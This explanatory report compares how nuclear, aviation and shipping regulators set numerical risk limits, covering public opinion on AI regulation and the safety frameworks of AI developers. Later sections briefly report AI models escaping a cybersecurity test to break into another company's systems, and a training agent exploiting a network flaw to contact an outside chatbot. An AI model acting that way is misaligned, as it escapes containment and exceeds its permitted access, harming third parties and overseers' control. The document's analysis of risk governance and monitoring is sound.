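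People may also prefer a middle course that the question does not offer. In a survey by the Australian foundation Minderoo, the most popular approach was regulation that balances safety and innovation. When the pollsters removed that option, 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones (*AI attitudes report February 2026*, 2026). SARA also made people choose, and 74% were more worried about too little regulation than too much. Forced choices like these don't measure how strongly people lean toward stricter regulation.

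### Asking how fast to go

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), gives these results:

| Position | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Develop advanced AI as quickly as possible | 5% |
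| Do not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% |
| Pause advanced AI immediately until it is proven safe | 64% support |
| Develop AI slowly, with heavy regulation | 73% support |

The second row combines two different views. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster Bryson Gillette reports that 30% of adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed. The rest of the 64% would allow it once someone had proved it safe, but the poll did not specify what level of risk would count as safe. One person might have a risk threshold in mind, such as below one in a million, while another might be satisfied if most scientists were confident.

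Before answering, participants read a description of superhuman AI. It was fairly balanced in mentioning both the "enormous benefits" that supporters expect and the "extreme risks" that critics fear. But participants also read that many researchers think such an AI could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. People who had never heard this may have become more cautious.

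Participants rated each approach separately, so they could support several. Regulating AI like ordinary software was the third most popular approach overall, ahead of an immediate pause, which 64% supported. Since at least 64% supported each of these two approaches, at least 28% must have supported both, although a government probably could not do both at once. Some participants may have agreed with anything that sounded responsible.

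Stranger still, 23% of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, while 66% called it a good reason. Some of the 23% may not have believed the danger was real, and others probably misread the question and meant that extinction would be bad. Confusion may well have played a part, since 79% of the people who knew most about what AI can do called extinction a good reason, compared with 48% of those who knew least.

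### Would people stand by their answers?

Survey participants don't have to live with their choices. They lose nothing by supporting a ten-year delay, whereas an actual delay might mean that a parent dies of a disease that AI could have cured. People who say they would wait might change their minds when they saw what they were giving up. But people who accept a 1% risk on a questionnaire might also refuse it if they had to sign a consent form for their children. Researchers can't easily use real choices to correct these errors, since no individual can choose how much risk of an AI catastrophe to bear.

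Another concern is anchoring, the tendency for a number in a question to pull answers towards it. SARA's question described a risk falling from 5% to 0.5%. The starting figure has some basis in expert opinion. The University of Queensland's *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* reports that most AI researchers in three large surveys gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from superhuman AI. But a participant who had never thought about the probability may have taken 5% as an established fact. Support for the delay might have been much lower if the survey had described a fall from 0.05% to 0.005%, which is also a tenfold reduction but would save only a hundredth as many lives in expectation.

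That comparison would also test whether people pay attention to scale. Many people respond to the kind of good a policy does and hardly notice the amount. If they would support a ten-year delay equally strongly whether it saved 360 million expected lives or 3.6 million, their answer shows approval of safety and can't be used to calculate a limit. SARA instead varied the length of the delay. When it increased from ten years to 50, support fell from 80% to somewhere above 50%, so some people took the length into account. Most did not change their answer, although the break-even point had fallen by 80%. They may have cared so much about future generations that 50 years seemed short, or paid little attention to the number.

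The Future of Life Institute's poll shows a similar pattern. Extinction (66%) and the concentration of power in its creators' hands (65%) were almost equally popular as reasons not to develop superhuman AI. The highest rating respondents could give was "very good reason", a ceiling like that of the six-point scales in Brauner and colleagues' survey.

The last difficulty is that some people refuse to trade any risk of catastrophe for benefits. Among the Australians who rejected a 1% risk, some might have accepted one in 1,000 or one in a million. Others may believe that nobody should risk everyone's lives for any benefit. Economists often treat such answers as protests and leave them out of their estimates. Doing that here would remove a view about the question the survey asked and make the public seem more tolerant of risk than it is. Yet no regulator could adopt a limit of zero, because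 every course of action, including doing without AI, carries some risk of catastrophe.

People do make trade-offs about AI when the stakes are lower. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 people in Germany about using generative AI to advise people on legal problems and to propose settlements to their disputes. Earlier surveys had mostly measured how risky people thought such uses were, which does not show what they fear or what would reassure them. Kieslich and colleagues also asked which specific risks and benefits people expected and how they weighed them against each other. Someone might worry that a chatbot is biased but still welcome it because they can't afford a lawyer. Participants identified a wide range of risks and benefits and often weighed them in complex ways.

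This makes it less likely that people who refuse a risk of catastrophe are just unable to handle trade-offs. But people mostly choose whether to risk bad legal advice, as they do with a chatbot's medical advice, and a court can sometimes correct the damage, whereas nobody could reverse a catastrophe. Researchers could find out how much these differences matter by asking people who reject a 1% risk whether they would accept a risk of one in 1,000, one in a million and so on, and then asking why they stopped where they did.

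## How did nuclear power, aviation and other industries decide how much risk is tolerable?

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators of nuclear power, aircraft and ships mainly used three methods to set risk limits: looking at the risks people already bear, copying another industry or country, and weighing costs against benefits. Regulators set most of these limits without surveying people about what chance of a disaster they would accept.

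### Where the numbers came from

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, looked at the risks people already bear. In HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), officials compared nuclear power with dangerous jobs, road travel and household electricity. They revised the document in 1992, and that version gives these levels:

| Yearly risk of death | What HSE used it for | What HSE compared it with |
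|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should face | The most that large groups of workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | The average risk of dying in a road accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | A stricter benchmark for new nuclear power stations | What a new station could achieve |
| 1 in 1 million | The level below which a risk is "broadly acceptable" | The risk of electrocution at home |

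HSE based the workers' limit and the one-in-a-million level on how people behave, much as Starr had done. For the public, HSE thought the limit should clearly be at least ten times as strict as the one for workers, so it chose one in 10,000, and then noted that the road risk happened to be the same. If HSE had used Starr's factor of 1,000 for involuntary risks, the public limit would have been one in a million.

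Engineers usually trace aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours to the accident record. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. To keep new designs from doing worse, regulators divided that rate equally among the roughly 100 possible failures they assumed could destroy an aircraft. The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure separately, and the combined chance of a catastrophic failure can be up to 100 times as high.

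Most regulators seem to have copied a limit from elsewhere, which may be why so many use one in a million a year for the risk to an individual. In *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials*, Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues (2020) surveyed existing limits on behalf of the American railway regulator and recommended treating an involuntary risk of death as acceptable if it is below three in ten million a year.

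The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compared nuclear power with coal. Its advisory committee on reactor safety used an estimate that a coal-fired plant's pollution kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). In 1980, the committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, and should aim for fewer than two. The comparison makes sense because both industries produce electricity, but it would be much harder to find an industry whose benefits resemble those of AI.

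Few regulators have done a full cost–benefit analysis, but those in international shipping came close. They estimated aviation's benefit per death, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Suppose airlines earned $1 billion for each person killed. A class of ships that earned $100 million a year could then cause no more than 0.1 deaths a year. They chose aviation because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record, so their method also involved copying a standard from another industry. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since a company may earn little from a scientific advance that helps everyone.

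### What happens between the two British levels

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes between tolerating a risk and accepting it. People who tolerate a risk put up with it for some benefit and expect someone to keep it under control and reduce it further where possible, whereas people who accept a risk are content to leave it roughly as it is.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) normally regards a risk to the public as unacceptable, whatever the benefits, if a person's chance of being killed is above one in 10,000 a year. It does not usually ask for further safety measures if the chance is below one in a million a year. Between these levels, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety.

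For example, an accident that would kill ten people might have a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, and a new valve might prevent it for 20 years. The valve would save

10 × 1/10,000 × 20 = 0.02 expected lives.

British officials valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the valve's benefit would be worth £33,000. If the valve cost £100,000, it would fail an ordinary cost–benefit test. Under ALARP, the company might still have to buy it, because a cost about three times the benefit is not necessarily grossly disproportionate.

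The law does not specify a ratio. HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, mentions a suggested maximum of ten. At that ratio, the company would have to pay up to £330,000 for the valve. The ratio should be higher for risks near the upper limit and lower for those near the bottom of the band, but the guidance left unclear how quickly the ratio should change.

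HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) bases the upper limit on risk on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, so no benefit to other people can justify exceeding it. Costs and benefits count only below that limit. HSE also expects operators to follow good practice in their industry, whatever the estimated risk.

The upper limit rarely matters, because most British industries are much safer than it requires. HSE put the risk to most people living near a nuclear power station at about one in a million a year. ALARP is therefore usually the rule that requires companies to reduce risk further. Without it, a company could stop improving safety as soon as the risk fell below one in 10,000, even if spending another £1,000 would halve the risk.

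### How the British limits became public

HSE published its limits because of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk" and that people had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk as a first step, so that the public, experts and Parliament could comment on them. Until then, officials had tended to leave questions about the size of industrial risks to experts, some of whom thought that most people could not understand the numbers or did not want to.

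HSE published the document on 4 February 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. The government had already approved Sizewell B, so public comments on the limits came too late to affect the decision that had led to their publication.

In November 1988, HSE published all the comments it had received. Michael Barnes, a barrister, then examined the document at another inquiry, into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point in Somerset. He suggested a risk limit of one in 100,000 a year for the public, ten times as strict as HSE's. HSE kept one in 10,000 as the limit for large plants in every industry, but adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations because they could meet it. Barnes also proposed that the average risk to a plant's workers should not exceed one in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a standard because an operator could lower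 the average by counting more low-risk workers.

HSE wrote that the people who bear a risk should make the final judgment about whether it is tolerable, and that Parliament and the public should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. But HSE officials chose the numerical limits, with advice from outside experts. HSE answered to a commission whose members represented employers, employees, local authorities and the public, and ministers answered to Parliament for nuclear safety. The public could therefore influence the limits through comments, inquiries and elections. The clearest result of this influence is the stricter benchmark for new stations, which came from an inquiry where people could question the regulator's reasoning in detail.

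### The American safety goals

American law has required "adequate protection" from nuclear accidents since 1954, but Congress left it to the regulator to decide what that meant. The regulator had no good way to express it as a probability until 1975, because engineers had no method for estimating a reactor's overall risk. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) advisory committee recommended numerical safety goals, and a presidential commission told the NRC to state more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be.

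The NRC opened the question to outsiders earlier than HSE did. In 1981, it held two workshops where people from industry, public interest groups and universities discussed possible goals. It published a draft for public comment in February 1982, revised it in 1983, tried it out for two years and adopted the final version in 1986.

Under the final goals, a nuclear plant should not significantly add to anyone's risk of death. Its risks to society should also be comparable to or lower than those of other practical ways to generate electricity. The NRC expressed this in two numbers:

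- For an average person within one mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of a fatal cancer from all other causes.

If one person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the limit on prompt deaths is a thousandth of that, or one in two million a year. If one in 500 dies of cancer each year, the limit on cancer deaths is one in 500,000 a year. Both limits fall as the accident and cancer death rates fall, whereas HSE's limits stay the same until someone changes them.

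The NRC made several changes between the 1982 draft and the final version. In 1983, it removed a statement that the risks to society should be as low as reasonably achievable, the American counterpart of ALARP. In 1986, it dropped a limit of one in 10,000 a year on the chance of a large-scale core melt, and a rule that weighed the cost of a safety improvement against its benefit, valued at $1,000 per person-rem (a unit of radiation exposure added up over everyone exposed). It also averaged the cancer risk over people within ten miles of the plant instead of 50, which made the goal stricter because people farther away face less risk and lower the average.

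It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the public. The NRC attributes the 1983 revision to comments from its advisory committee, the industry and the public together. The change to ten miles came from a group of senior NRC staff, and the advisory committee supported it. Many industry commenters argued that 0.1% was too strict and 1% would be more appropriate, but the NRC kept 0.1%.

The NRC's commissioners made the final decision and did not make the goals binding on individual plants. Staff use the goals to help judge whether the regulations are strict enough, but plants must still comply with the regulations, and the NRC will not grant or refuse a licence based on the goals alone. Comments could therefore influence how the NRC judged its own rules, but had a less direct effect on whether a particular plant could operate.

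### Limits on large accidents

Neither of the two American numbers limits how many people one accident may kill. If each person's risk were the same, a plant with a million people living nearby could meet them as easily as a plant with a thousand. Some regulators therefore also set a limit on an F–N curve, a graph of the frequency (F) of events that kill N or more people.

To draw the curve for a chemical site, an analyst lists the possible accidents with their frequencies and death tolls. Suppose the first of three accidents would kill 10 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the second would kill 100 and has a chance of 1 in 10,000, and the third would kill 1,000 and has a chance of 1 in 100,000. For each death toll, the analyst adds up the frequencies of all accidents that kill at least that many people. The frequency of accidents that kill 100 or more is 1/10,000 + 1/100,000,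 or 11 in 100,000 a year.

The regulator can draw its limit as a straight line on the same graph, because both axes are logarithmic (each step multiplies the number by ten). A site fails if its curve rises above the line at any point. If the line has a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. If the slope is −2, it must be 100 times as rare, so the regulator treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as much worse than 100 accidents that kill ten each.

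The Dutch nuclear regulator uses the steeper slope, with limits of one in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill ten people, one in ten million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000. The NRC's advisory committee proposed a milder weighting in 1980, with a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2. If the committee meant this as an exponent, 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as 1,000<sup>1.2</sup>, or about 4,000. The NRC did not include the weighting in its goals. In its guidance for inspectors, HSE assumed a slope of −1 and noted that researchers had questioned giving large accidents extra weight.

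Official limits for large accidents differ enormously. Koessler and colleagues, citing a survey by Ehrhart and colleagues, report that the acceptable frequency of an event that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million a year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion a year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Part of the gap may arise because the limits cover different activities. Even so, an AI developer that borrowed one of these limits could justify very different numbers depending on which regulator it chose.

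### From 50 deaths to eight billion

Britain also has a limit for accidents at major industrial sites. HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. A slope is enough to extend this to any number of deaths:

F = 1/5,000 × (50/N)<sup>a</sup>

Here, *a* is 1 for a slope of −1 and 2 for a slope of −2. The results are:

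| Deaths (N) | Yearly limit with a slope of −1 | Yearly limit with a slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1.25 × 10<sup>−12</sup> (1 in 800 billion) | 8 × 10<sup>−21</sup> (about 1 in 130 quintillion) |

For human extinction, the choice of slope changes the limit by a factor of 160 million. Even the more lenient limit allows such an event only once in 800 billion years, or about 58 times the age of the universe. Asteroids as large as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs strike roughly once in 100 million years, which is thousands of times more often than that limit allows.

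The limit is so strict because it was originally set for a single industrial site. With a slope of −1, the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths is always 0.01, or one expected death per century. The aviation standard would allow a yearly extinction risk of one in 53 million, about 15,000 times what this limit allows.

HSE's criterion came from Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and chemical installations on the Thames estuary. After safety improvements there, HSE estimated that the yearly chance of a major accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties was about one in 5,000. Parliament discussed HSE's reports, and ministers judged that the remaining risk was just tolerable. The criterion therefore reflects one political decision about one place, where the alternative was to close or rebuild existing installations. HSE never meant it to apply to anything like extinction.

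HSE warned that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Human extinction differs from a chemical accident far more than either of those does, because it would leave no one to compensate the victims' families, find the cause and change the rules, as survivors could after an explosion at Canvey Island. HSE also believed that society refuses to accept some risks, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. A line on an F–N graph cannot represent that view, because it implies that a disaster of any size is tolerable if it is rare enough.

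The criterion had limited force even at industrial sites. In its guidance, HSE told inspectors not to enforce further safety measures where the only concern was the number of people an accident might kill. It expected companies to make reasonably cheap improvements voluntarily.

### What these industries know that AI developers do not

A limit is useful only if someone can tell whether an activity meets it. Airlines have flown for so many hours that regulators can count accidents and check whether their estimates were roughly right. Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for that, so engineers start with the failure rates of components. They work out which combinations of failures would release radioactive material and add up the chances of those combinations. They then estimate where the wind would carry the material and how large a dose people would receive.

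These estimates are least reliable on human error. At Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, operators switched off safety systems, and engineers cannot calculate precisely how often that will happen. HSE allowed for such mistakes by judging that, in a well-designed station, they would raise the chance of a large release less than tenfold. AI developers lack a good basis for a similar allowance. They have few incidents to learn from, no established failure rates for a model's parts and a poor understanding of why models fail, so the unknown causes of a catastrophe could matter much more than the known ones.

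Nuclear regulators also know roughly who is in danger. The American goals cover people within one mile or ten miles of a plant, and British engineers can calculate the risk to someone who lives half a mile away. Companies offer AI models worldwide, and a cyberattack or an epidemic could harm people anywhere. Koessler and colleagues conclude that a limit for AI may have to cover the whole world. It would also have to cover a suitable period of time. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's business cycle but would miss harm from a terrorist group that needed three years to develop a weapon.

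A risk limit has to apply to a countable unit, such as a flight-hour or a reactor, so the total risk also depends on the number of units. In 1988, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. It dropped the programme-wide limit in 1992 because nobody knew how safe future designs would be and the government would have to decide on new stations one at a time. It kept a limit for each plant. AI developers also release models one at a time. If they released 20 in a year and each added a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, every model could meet a limit set at that level, but the combined risk would be about one in 500.

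## What limits on risk have AI developers set, and who inside them decides?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, but none contains a true risk threshold, such as the limit a nuclear regulator can set on how likely a fatal accident may be. The developers rely mainly on capability thresholds, and people inside each company judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

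The table below compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. It gives the date of each version because companies revise these documents often.

| Developer and version | Severe harm | Numerical limit | Baseline | Who decides |
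|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | None | For novel weapons, the AI models of 2023 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None | Tools available in 2021 | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
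| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe" harm, with no death toll | None | Harm the model would add | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, February 2025 | Listed scenarios for cyber, chemical and biological attacks | None | Existing tools and resources | Senior leaders |
| xAI, August 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control | Test scores only | Not needed for test scores | Employees named as "risk owners" |

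Developers define severe harm very differently. An attack that killed 500 people and did little economic damage would not meet OpenAI's definition. Anthropic's general definition gives no death toll, but for novel chemical and biological weapons the company has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

xAI's numbers look like risk thresholds but measure something else. In 2025, the company said it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions, on subjects such as biological weapons, and lied in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty. A terrorist can ask the same question in many ways. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give him a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The score also leaves out how useful the answer would be and how many terrorists are asking.

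A published number also isn't a sign that a company is strict. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh, while Anthropic came first overall and OpenAI led on risk assessment. The index covers much more than thresholds, so it is only indirect evidence about the quality of each company's limits.

### How Anthropic gave up its promise on total risk

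Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company defined capability levels and the safeguards that each level required to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. It promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", but the company never gave a probability for "acceptable".

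Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this promise with two separate lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, keeps the same division:

| Capability | What Anthropic plans to do | What Anthropic thinks every developer should show |
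|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its present safeguards | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | Even well-funded groups will not become significantly more likely to cause one |
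| Sabotaging important work, if the model has dangerous aims | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | Models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Improve security, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish reviewed reports | Neither states, company insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

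The last column comes closest to a limit on risk. But "significantly more likely" could mean an increase of one in a million or one in 100. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that it will meet these standards, though it expects to for known weapons and for sabotage.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to competition. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledges that this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

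Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He also considers flexibility the new policy's basic design principle. His objection about broken promises has some force, even though the old promise had no number in it, because outsiders could at least check whether Anthropic had the safeguards that earlier versions listed for a given capability. Outsiders will find it harder to check whether an argument for safety is "strong", and Anthropic warns that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

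In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

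Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor. That may be the most dangerous situation, though by Anthropic's reasoning a pause by one company would also achieve the least there. Anthropic remains free to pause, as it did with general releases in November 2026, but outsiders can't hold it to doing so because it hasn't promised to.

### Who approves the risk at Anthropic?

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the company's released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The company must explain in each report whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. Staff experts draft the report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the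 assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

After deciding, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. The company announced in July that the trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee.

The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer thought that a model had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe but that its benefits were worth it, the policy would not require anyone else to vote. If they argued instead that a competitor's model already posed nearly the same danger, both bodies would have to agree. Scrutiny therefore depends on the kind of argument the executives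 use. A rule that required approval above a certain level of risk would make more sense, but it would need a numerical threshold.

A developer's explanation of why the benefits of its work justify the risks can be short. Anthropic's February 2026 report has about four pages on the benefits of the company operating at the frontier of AI, such as making safer practices practical and informing the world about AI. The section weighing overall risk against benefit is less than a page long. It follows 85 pages on particular risks and other matters, so the company did not skip the analysis. But deciding whether the benefits justify the risks is the value judgment, and the report gives outsiders the least reasoning to dispute on that decision.

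Anthropic must get outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't assess its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can criticise the reasoning and disagree in public, but they cannot stop a release.

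METR reviewed one section of the August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company could veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. This is a much weaker check than the NRC's power over a reactor or the full review in Anthropic's own policy, which lets a reviewer publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. METR expects different terms in future.

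Anthropic also shares the complete report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it had promised the complete report to all staff with ordinary security clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Employees can report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These rules make it harder for executives to hide a risk, but they don't give employees any say in how much risk is acceptable.

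### Likelihoods in words

Anthropic's August 2026 report gave two of the four main dangers worse ratings than in February, although none was rated above "low", according to the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had discovered that a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests, had left a gap in its protection against chemical and biological weapons for 11 months, so its earlier assessment had been too favourable.

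Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) expresses likelihoods in words in its headings. These describe severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, undetected by Anthropic, as "very unlikely". They also describe the company as "somewhat likely" to prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

On their own, these phrases fit very different risks. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that a model is misaligned and Anthropic fails to prevent the resulting harm is 5% × 40%, or one in 50. If the phrases mean 0.1% and 80%, it is one in 5,000. The chance of catastrophe would be lower in both cases, because the model would also need the ability and opportunity to cause one. But a reader who would accept a risk of one in 5,000 might well refuse one in 50, and could still agree with the same sentence as a reader who would accept either.

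Publishing the reasoning still has value. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it could have withheld. Anthropic's report also covers an unreleased system, Model 2. Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2 and was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

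### OpenAI's thresholds in 2026

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds for each danger it tracks. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards to the company's leaders, who can accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI does not say what probability of severe harm would count as sufficiently small.

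In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the main model involved because it had underestimated the model's abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company paused about two weeks of training, put its largest planned training run on hold and began to rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

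Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had crossed the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had put in that category. The project continued with stronger safeguards, as intended under the framework, and OpenAI was left to decide when they were strong enough.

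One of the new safeguards, monitoring Astra and other highly capable models during training, takes roughly 20% more computing power, according to a published figure. To weigh that increase under ALARP, OpenAI would have to estimate how much risk the monitoring removes.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI has changed the staff who assess risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

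Older industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

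A safety case also needs a definition of "safe enough". An operator in another industry can try to show that its plant meets a regulator's limit, but an AI developer with no limit can show only that the risk seems low enough to the developer itself.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. The most detailed account of it is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

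OpenAI's main safeguards change as a model moves from research to internal use. During research, OpenAI relies on keeping models off the internet and monitoring them, because it does not yet trust their training to prevent harm. Once staff begin to use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's good behaviour. OpenAI describes this step as a major change in risk. Because the step comes before public release, a limit that applied only to release would not cover it.

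An incident on 20 September shows why the reviews matter. During training, an AI agent found a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to 日本時事新聞, it can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop; the delay will still be long if nobody gives that order quickly.

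OpenAI has also brought in more outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They may well find that a risk is larger than OpenAI thought, but OpenAI's leaders still decide whether a risk of that size is acceptable.

### How marginal risk can let the total climb

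All of these companies care about how much danger a model adds, which depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons with what people could do using the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. A company could also use its competitors' current models as its baseline. Because those keep improving, the same new model would seem to add less danger the longer its developer waits.

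There is a good argument for using current models as the baseline. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, a company that refuses to release an equally capable model protects almost nobody and gives up whatever good its model would have done. A limit set without this baseline could keep careful companies out of the market and make the world no safer.

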